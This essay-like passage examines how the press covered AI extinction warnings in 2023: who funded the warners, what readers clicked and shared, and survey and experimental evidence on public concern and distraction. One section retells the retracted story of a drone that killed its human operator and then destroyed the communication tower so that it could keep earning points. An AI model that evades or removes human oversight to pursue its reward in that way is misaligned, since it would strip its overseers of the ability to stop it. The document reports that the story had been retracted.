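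Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work, not to denounce everyone in these movements. She does not count how many stories left this out, and some included it. Reuters reported the Musk Foundation's donations, and CNN called the institute "a nonprofit backed by Musk". But those examples partly support her, because they named the backer readers already knew.

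A speaker's associations do not settle an argument, any more than an executive's motives do. Weiss-Blatt calls the movements' scenarios "riddled with holes", but her article does not list the holes, and the names of donors do not show that the scenarios are flawed.

Few readers could judge the argument for themselves, so they had to rely on trust, which made the signatories' associations matter more. A long list of names served as evidence for the argument, but that evidence is weaker if many of the signatories learned their opinions in the same place. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, as saying that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If Habryka is right, the agreement among rival executives in the extinction statement was less independent than it looked. But people can also share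 a view because the arguments for it are good, and donors tend to fund those who already agree with them, so a common source of money doesn't show that anyone bought an opinion.

Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak about AI risk, which makes his warnings hard to explain by financial interest. LeCun, his best-known opponent, worked for Meta, which was building its own AI systems. Reporters who asked Weiss-Blatt's three questions about everyone they quoted would have had to ask them about the sceptics too.

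## What readers clicked on and shared

A warning reaches few people unless they open the story or someone shares it, no matter who signed or paid for the warning. The virality explanation for the 2023 coverage is about these choices by readers. A story can get many clicks but few shares, or the reverse, which is lost when people sum up the explanation as "fear sells", as they often do.

### Reading, sharing and ranking

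Readership is the number of people who open a story, or the time they spend on it. Publishers track it on their own sites but seldom release the figures. According to the journalism site Poynter (2023), the measurement company Chartbeat considers reading time a better measure of success than page views, which advertisers still favour. The two measures can rank stories differently, since a shocking headline may attract many people who leave after one paragraph.

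Sharing is a separate matter, because many people share stories they have barely read, and most people read stories they would never share.

A platform's ranking system, the software that decides which posts appear near the top of someone's feed, can also spread a story by showing it to people whose friends never shared it. These systems often rank posts higher if they have already drawn a lot of reactions, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a story's success came from people and how much from the software. No one seems to have published figures on whether any platform promoted extinction stories in 2023, so the available evidence is about reading and sharing.

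### The argument from traffic

The usual argument has three premises:

1. Alarming stories about AI drew more readers than other stories about AI.
2. Editors saw this in their traffic figures.
3. Editors therefore published more alarming stories.

Each premise could be true without the next. Editors might know that frightening stories are popular and still choose stories for other reasons, as they do when they cover a dull budget. Even if all three premises are true, the argument can't explain the first alarming stories, because editors had no figures on clicks or shares for those when they published them. It also needs a further step to explain coverage of extinction in particular, since a story about a chatbot behaving strangely can be alarming too.

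### Three popular stories

Freethink collected the figures people most often cite for the idea that alarming stories drew more readers. The best comes from Steve Rose, who wrote one *Guardian* article about the best things AI might do and another about the worst. In mid-2023 he tweeted that the worst-case article had so far had five times as many readers as the other. Its headline quoted Yudkowsky's remark that everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second.

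This is a fairly good comparison, because the writer, the newspaper and the subject were the same. But Rose gave only a ratio, without the number of readers, and later deleted the tweet. Editors might also have put the worst-case article higher on the homepage because they expected it to do well, so the ratio might partly reflect that choice. The best-case article may just have had a duller headline. *AI Utopia or dystopia?* (Rose, 2023), which ran both halves together in the *Guardian Weekly*, put the cheerful half under the words "More intelligence will lead to better everything", which are much less gripping than the threat of sudden death.

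Ian Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" appeared in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. Hogarth wrote that such an AI could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He reported that the essay was the most-read story on the newspaper's website that day. That ranking only compares it with the day's other stories, and Hogarth did not say how far ahead it was. The *Financial Times* also charges for access, so its readers are not typical of the public.

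The third story is the *New York Times* account of Kevin Roose's February 2023 conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up his marriage. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called it one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history, but he did not work for the newspaper and may have been repeating something he had heard. The story was unsettling, with "creeped me out" in its front-page headline, but it was not about human extinction. It also described a new product doing something few people had seen a computer do, so novelty could explain its success about as well as alarm could.

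All three figures are single cases that somebody chose to mention, and two came from the writers. A journalist whose gloomy article drew few readers would have had less reason to tweet about it. Full lists of what people read on a site would be better evidence, but the few that exist give mixed results. Parse.ly's *Section Details Report for AI* (2023) gives page views for the AI section of the technology site Ars Technica from February to August. The most popular new post, with 102,288 views, was about GPT-4 and the video game *Minecraft*, but the report covers only eight new posts. Tech Policy Press, a specialist site, ranked its 25 most-read pieces of the year. A piece on an Indigenous perspective on generative AI came ninth, and a warning about AI propaganda came thirteenth. Readers of specialist sites may be less easily frightened than readers of the *Guardian*, or more tired of the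 subject.

### What people shared

In *The narratives shaping Artificial Intelligence discourse in 2023*, Corzo (2023) reported figures from NewsWhip, a company that tracks how people react to news online. Articles about AI received more than 17 million engagements (usually likes, comments and shares added together) in the first five months of 2023, compared with 15.8 million in all of 2022. The monthly average rose from about 1.3 million to about 3.4 million.

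Corzo also named the items that led several of the year's themes.

| Item | Engagements |
| --- | --- |
| Tweet by Musk about how Twitter was using AI | Over 191,000 |
| *New York Times* on Hinton leaving Google | Over 88,000 |
| Reuters on Musk's plan for a chatbot called "TruthGPT" | 61,000 |
| Business Insider on the rapper Ice Cube calling AI music "demonic" | Nearly 30,000 |

The story about Hinton drew more engagements than any other article about AI up to the end of May, and caused the year's biggest spike in interest. This is the best evidence that people shared warnings about AI more than other AI news. But people may also have shared the story because it involved a famous employer, a resignation and a "godfather" of AI, and it covered Hinton's worries about false photos and jobs as well as the threat to humanity. Musk's tweet contained no warning and drew more than twice as many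 engagements, though a tweet from such a large account is hardly comparable with a newspaper article.

The average article about AI drew very little reaction. NewsWhip's *The brands that are winning the artificial intelligence race in 2023* (2023), published earlier in the year, counted 293,600 articles and 6.59 million engagements since January, or about 22 engagements per article. Since a few hits like Hinton's raise the average, a typical article must have had even fewer. Newsrooms were therefore publishing huge numbers of AI stories that hardly anyone shared, perhaps hoping for a rare hit.

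The same count shows a major spike on 17 February, when Microsoft's Bing was in the news. Roose's conversation with the chatbot may have contributed. Neither NewsWhip article separates extinction from other worries about AI, and Corzo's came out on 1 June, too soon to measure the response to the extinction statement properly. A comment dismissing a story also counts as much as one agreeing with it, so engagement doesn't measure endorsement.

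### An experiment on headlines

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed thousands of randomised experiments from Upworthy, a website that became famous for its clickbait. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy randomly assigned visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded how often people clicked on each. Unlike popularity figures, these experiments can show whether gloomy wording itself attracts readers, because random assignment rules out the possibility that the results depend on gloomier people choosing gloomier stories.

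The researchers started with 22,743 experiments and kept the 12,448 that compared at least two headlines. These involved 53,699 headlines, which Upworthy had displayed about 205 million times. They used a standard word list to count the positive and negative words in each headline. They chose their hypotheses and methods before they received the main data, which stopped them from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one.

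In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word increased the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word reduced it by 1.0 per cent, both in relative terms. The average headline had a click rate of 1.39 per cent, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42 per cent, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 people who saw it. That would matter to a publisher with millions of visitors, but it is far too small to account for the *Guardian*'s ratio. If every negative word multiplied clicks by 1.023, a headline would need about 70 of them to get five times as many clicks.

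Words associated with fear made readers slightly less likely to click, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. When the proportion of fear words rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much headlines typically varied, the odds of a click fell by 0.7 per cent. Sad words raised the odds by the same amount, and angry words had no clear effect. The experiment supports the idea that bad news attracts readers but counts slightly against the idea that frightening news does.

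Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is because people read in private but share in public. Much of the earlier research linking fear and anger to popularity had studied sharing, where people also consider their reputation and which group they belong to. If they are right, a frightening headline about AI might get more shares than a calm one without getting more readers. Newsrooms that judged stories by page views would then draw different conclusions about such headlines from newsrooms that tracked shares on social media.

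None of this research tested AI stories. The researchers grouped the headlines into topics such as entertainment, parenting and government, and AI was not among them. The experiments also compared headlines for the same story. The results can help an editor word a headline, but they can't show whether a story about extinction would get more clicks than one about curing cancer. Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, so its readers may have been unusual. The word list was also crude, since the second most common word it counted as positive was "pretty", which often appears in phrases such as "pretty bad".

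### Whether editors followed the traffic

Editors could see which stories were popular. Newsrooms use Chartbeat to track how their stories are doing in real time, according to Poynter. Upworthy commonly required its editors to propose 25 headlines for a story, then tested the best ones. Rose and Hogarth both knew how their own articles had done.

The only evidence that editors then published more alarming stories about AI is fairly general testimony. Ryan Heath, who was a reporter at Axios, told Freethink that it "in no way surprises me that the negative scenario gets more clicks". Matthew Hutson of the *New Yorker* said that people tend to engage more with threatening news. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in 2024 that competition discourages careful reporting, because sensational technology stories take fewer resources and often attract more attention. Their experience in journalism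 gives their opinions some weight, but none of them described an editor who commissioned a story about extinction because an earlier one had done well.

Heath also gave a reason for negative coverage that doesn't depend on clicks. He said that accountability is one of the main purposes of news, and that congratulating a company on a great AI system holds nobody to account.

The *Guardian* commissioned both of Rose's articles before anyone knew which would be more popular, so the fivefold difference can't explain why it ran the worst-case article. Coverage also didn't become noticeably more alarmed after the successes of that spring. In Couaran and colleagues' monthly figures, the emphasis on risk in policy stories was almost the same from June to September as from March to May. If editors had just learned that alarm brought in readers, that emphasis should have risen. This is weak evidence,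 though, because the figures cover only policy stories.

A newspaper could check its own records to see whether a desk commissioned more stories about extinction in the weeks after one did unexpectedly well than in the weeks after one did badly. It would have to allow for events such as Hinton's resignation, which could increase both readership and the number of stories.

### The drone that killed its operator

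Popularity could also have affected the content of stories, if the most exciting version of each spread furthest. Retellings of Yudkowsky's op-ed had already dropped most of his reasons. Qualifications also disappeared in two stories from the first week of June 2023.

On 23 and 24 May the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on air combat in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) is a summary of the conference that takes about half an hour to read. A few paragraphs near the end, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", describe a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Skynet is the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

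Hamilton told the audience about a drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human operator's permission for each attack. Sometimes the operator said no, which kept it from earning points. "It killed the operator," he said. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it. The story resembles the argument for extinction risk on a small scale.

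The article quotes Hamilton as saying that this had happened in a computer simulation: "We were training it in simulation". Some social media posts left that detail out. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduces a tweet, shared hundreds of times, which said that the Air Force had trained a drone and that it "started attacking the human operators". The word "simulation" appeared only in an attached screenshot. Tuquero's fact-check for PolitiFact, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (2023), reports that an Instagram video of 2 June said one drone in training "had a mind of its own".

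News reports about the talk appeared on Thursday 1 June, according to the South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator*. The next day the Society added a notice to its website saying Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke". There had been no simulation, only a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run such a test and would not need one to see that this was "a plausible outcome". Jalopnik acknowledged in *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* that it was among the outlets that had picked up the original story.

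An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that Hamilton's comments seemed to have been "taken out of context". That is hard to accept if the Society quoted him correctly, because he said plainly that "we" trained the system. People sharing the story made it worse by leaving out that it was about a simulation, but the more important qualification was missing from the start: none of it had happened. Any outlet could have found this out by asking the Air Force before publishing.

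The same article reported a warning from Wyn Bowen, a professor at King's College London, that a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea might lead Russia to use two or three nuclear weapons, possibly against targets in NATO countries. This warning was at least as alarming as the drone story, and it concerned an ongoing war. Yet fact-checkers were soon tracking the drone story, not the warning, across three social networks. The drone story may have spread more because it resembled a film and appeared two days after the extinction statement than because of the danger it described.

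### "Two years"

Matt Clifford, who was advising the British prime minister on AI, gave an interview to the TV channel TalkTV on 5 June. *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), a PA news agency report in the Irish Times, quotes him at length. He was worried about people using AI to make biological weapons or launch cyber attacks. He said the models he expected in two years could create threats "that could kill many humans – not all humans".

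Clifford discussed extinction separately. When the interviewer asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he answered, "I think it is not zero." He also said that two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum" of forecasts for when computers would surpass human intelligence.

The *Irish Times* headline, about technology that could "help produce killer weapons within two years", was accurate. The next day, *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and ‘kill many humans’* (McShane, 2023), from the radio station LBC, still mentioned weapons but left out "not all humans". The headline of Global Player's *The Prime Minister's adviser says AI could 'kill many humans'* put the killing "within 2 years" and dropped the weapons, so AI seemed to be doing the killing by itself. The text below it said AI could overtake human intelligence and kill many people within two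 years, combining two of Clifford's points into one forecast. The picture caption on a story by Hindhaugh (2023) in the *Euro Weekly News* was "AI could wipe out humans warn experts", although Clifford had said he did not mean all humans.

Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser* reported that Clifford put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at "zero". It had left out the word "not", which made him sound calmer than he was. The same article said that society might have just two years to save the world.

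Clifford said the headlines about two years did not reflect his views, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*. He wrote on Twitter that the risks were real but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance".

Readers who shared the story probably did little of this damage. McShane's opening sentence matches PA's nearly word for word, so LBC seems to have worked from the agency's report, which included all of Clifford's qualifications. Newsrooms removed the qualifications when they wrote headlines, captions and summaries, within about a day of the interview. They may have expected the shorter version to attract more clicks, or just found "not all humans" hard to fit into a headline.

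The short version of the warning was soon familiar enough to joke about. Nerlich describes a cartoon in which a man in a pub has heard that AI could kill humans within two years and tells his friend that, on the plus side, they can stop worrying about climate change.

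## Whether the coverage changed what readers worried about

People can read and share an alarming article without changing what they worry about. Whether the 2023 coverage made readers more concerned about extinction is a separate question from whether it made them less concerned about harms AI was already causing. A reader who became more worried about both would be evidence for the first effect and against the second.

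### The op-ed, the Fox clip and 350 Americans

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, tested seven news items on 350 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It gave each item to a different group of 50. One item was Yudkowsky's op-ed in *Time*, and another was a Fox News video called "White House responds to concerns about AI development". Fox News ran a video with that title alongside its story about the briefing, and the caption describes Doocy questioning Jean-Pierre. The people shown the video therefore almost certainly watched the exchange that had made the press room laugh, though it's unclear from the caption how much of the laughter was included.

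Before and after, everyone listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years, estimated the chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The researchers counted someone's awareness as having risen if AI joined or moved up their list.

| Item | Share whose awareness rose | Rise in average estimate | Rise in average concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
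| *The Economist*, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with the psychologist Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, Yudkowsky's op-ed | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article about Hinton | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video of the briefing | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The table leaves out a second *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, which raised estimates by only about 4 points but concern by 1.3. Every group became more worried on average, including the people who watched Doocy and Jean-Pierre. Yudkowsky's op-ed raised estimates the most, but it did not have the largest effect on the other two measures.

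The gap between the op-ed and the video is less certain than it looks. Awareness rose in 24 of the 50 people who read the op-ed and about 15 of the 50 who watched the video, and a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. In groups this small, one person whose estimate goes from 10 to 60 per cent also raises the average by a full point. A few jumps like that may explain much of the video group's 8-point rise, because its median estimate moved much less.

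The Observatory suspects that trust explains the difference. More than 80 per cent of the people who saw items from the other outlets trusted the source to some degree, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox. That may be right, but the op-ed also gave reasons for its prediction, while Doocy gave none. Showing people the same text under different logos would separate the two explanations.

Prolific's users also differ from typical Americans. A commenter on the Observatory's results pointed out that these users are well educated and that 74 per cent had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, which might make them unusually hard for Fox to persuade.

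The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. People who answer a question twice, with an article about AI in between, can guess what the researchers hope to find. Some may have added AI to their list only because they had just read about it. The Observatory also measured the effects immediately, so the results don't show whether anybody was still worried a month later. It also wanted the items to work, which is a reason for someone without that interest to repeat the study.

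In a second post about the surveys, the Existential Risk Observatory reported that support for the pause letter's six-month halt rose from 24 to 39 per cent. Support for a government ban, if the laboratories would not pause quickly, rose from 22 to 35 per cent. (The post gives the number of participants as 300, although seven groups of 50 make 350.) Support for a pause was highest in the CNN and CNBC groups, at 54 per cent, but participants in both groups had just heard a pause recommended in the news item.

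Fox was again the exception, with support for a pause falling after exposure. The researchers also asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average rose by 1.5 points among Yudkowsky's readers but only 0.3 among those who watched the video. The video seems to have made its viewers slightly more uneasy without giving them much reason to act.

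### Who changes their mind

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 suggests that such warnings mostly change the views of people who are new to them. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the opinions of 89 people before and after an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments with him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

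Audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. More than half (54 people) kept the same answer, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, close to the 11 points for Yudkowsky's readers in 2023. People who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

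Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity with the argument and people's estimates before the event, which counts against the obvious explanation that those who knew the argument had already been persuaded by it. The effect of hearing the argument may wear off, or newcomers who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may already be unusually worried. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because the audience chose to come, the speaker helped to write the study, and there was again no control group.

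### Public opinion after the spring of 2023

Before showing anyone an article, the Existential Risk Observatory found that 12.3 per cent of its participants in April 2023 named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9 per cent in December 2022. In its post, the Observatory describes this as growth of 178 per cent, but the new figure is 178 per cent of the old one, so the growth was 78 per cent.

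The increase could have come from stories about extinction or from the arrival of ChatGPT, which at least 80 per cent of each April group had heard of. The increase also started from a very low level. Even after the pause letter and the op-ed, almost nine in ten participants did not think of AI when asked what might end humanity.

Far more people express concern when the question names the danger. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults, 46 per cent said they were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. According to Kestin and Soares, 70 per cent of American voters in another YouGov poll that July agreed with the wording of the extinction statement. Depending on the survey cited, a journalist could have reported that an eighth, nearly half or most of the public took the risk seriously.

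Pew's long-running question about AI in daily life gives the best evidence that public attitudes changed in early 2023. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in mid-December 2022 to 52 per cent at the start of August 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent in every survey since. The timing fits the spring's warnings and the spread of chatbots equally well, and people may have been thinking about their jobs.

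Concern about extinction did not level off in the same way. The share of Americans worried that AI would end the human race had fallen to 36 per cent by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*, though the YouGov survey it cites was much smaller. YouGov found that the share rose again during 2025. Unprompted mentions rose from 15 per cent in April 2024 to 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

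The number of people naming AI does not match the coverage very well. In the monthly figures from Couaran and colleagues, policy stories emphasized risk much less in late 2025 than in early 2024, yet more people were naming AI. The Observatory guesses that the latest rise came from faster improvement in AI and heavy media attention to a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems. If so, people were responding to events that the press reported rather than to warnings.

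### The distraction argument

The second claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, present the critics' case as an argument with two premises. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the critics might have stated the argument differently.

The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about future systems. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from these premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

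Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the talk of risk. They add that some of the money could pay for work on present harms. They also point out that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the extinction statement, as well as executives. That reply is rather weak, since a list of signatories doesn't show who has access to ministers.

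Neither premise mentions ordinary readers. According to a simpler version of the argument that does, people have limited attention and stories about extinction use some of it up, so people care less about biased software or lost jobs and put less pressure on governments to act. Limited attention does not guarantee this, because people might read about extinction instead of football, and a story about one danger from AI might make them more alert to the others.

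### Testing distraction with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk made people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

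Researchers randomly assigned people to see five headlines with opening sentences about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

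People who saw the extinction headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who saw nothing, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect is modest, but because the experiments included a control group, they are better evidence than the Observatory's that such stories raise concern.

In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms as well, raising their ratings by 0.18 points. If the distraction argument were right, those ratings should have fallen. The only result that favours the critics came from the second experiment, in which participants who saw extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical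 significance (p = 0.051).

The earlier result did not recur in the third experiment, where the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The published figures imply that the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every harm instead of one picked at random. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

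Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously in the University of Zurich's press release than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

The experiments have a limitation that more participants would not fix. By February 2024, people in the control group had lived through a year of headlines about extinction. The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, so comparing the groups would not reveal any distraction that the 2023 coverage had already caused in both. The main ratings also let people score every danger highly, but distraction concerns what people do when they have to choose.

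A newer study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), provides a little evidence on this. The researchers gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, participants thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Their expectations about AI replacing doctors, teachers and other workers hardly changed, so the fear of catastrophe did not displace the subject of jobs. The results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive, but the survey used different statements before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

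Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI in October 2025 and asked which was the most and the least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last of six themes overall, and no better than fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This ranking is evidence that two and a half years of extinction stories had not driven nearer harms out of people's minds. The researchers are campaigners who want to talk to the public about everyday harms, but they also want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, so it isn't clear that they wanted this result.

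### Editors, funders and legislators

The critics were often talking about institutions, which may behave quite differently from survey respondents. A reader can worry about extinction and bias at the same time, but an editor with one reporter covering AI has to choose between stories, and a parliament has limited time for debate. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction, treating Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

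About 3 per cent of AI stories mentioned existential risk, so these stories could have pushed out only a limited amount of other coverage. They could still have displaced a few important investigations or front-page stories.

President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous future systems. Britain's summit a few days later concentrated on the most advanced systems, with several sessions on misuse and loss of control. A House of Lords committee later said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The peers had evidently heard the critics' argument. It is much harder to find out whether other legislators would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, because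 no country offers a comparison.

According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people who campaign about extinction long feared the opposite, that taking up everyday concerns such as job losses would push extinction off the legislative agenda altogether. Some now hope that those concerns will persuade legislators to consider extinction risk too.
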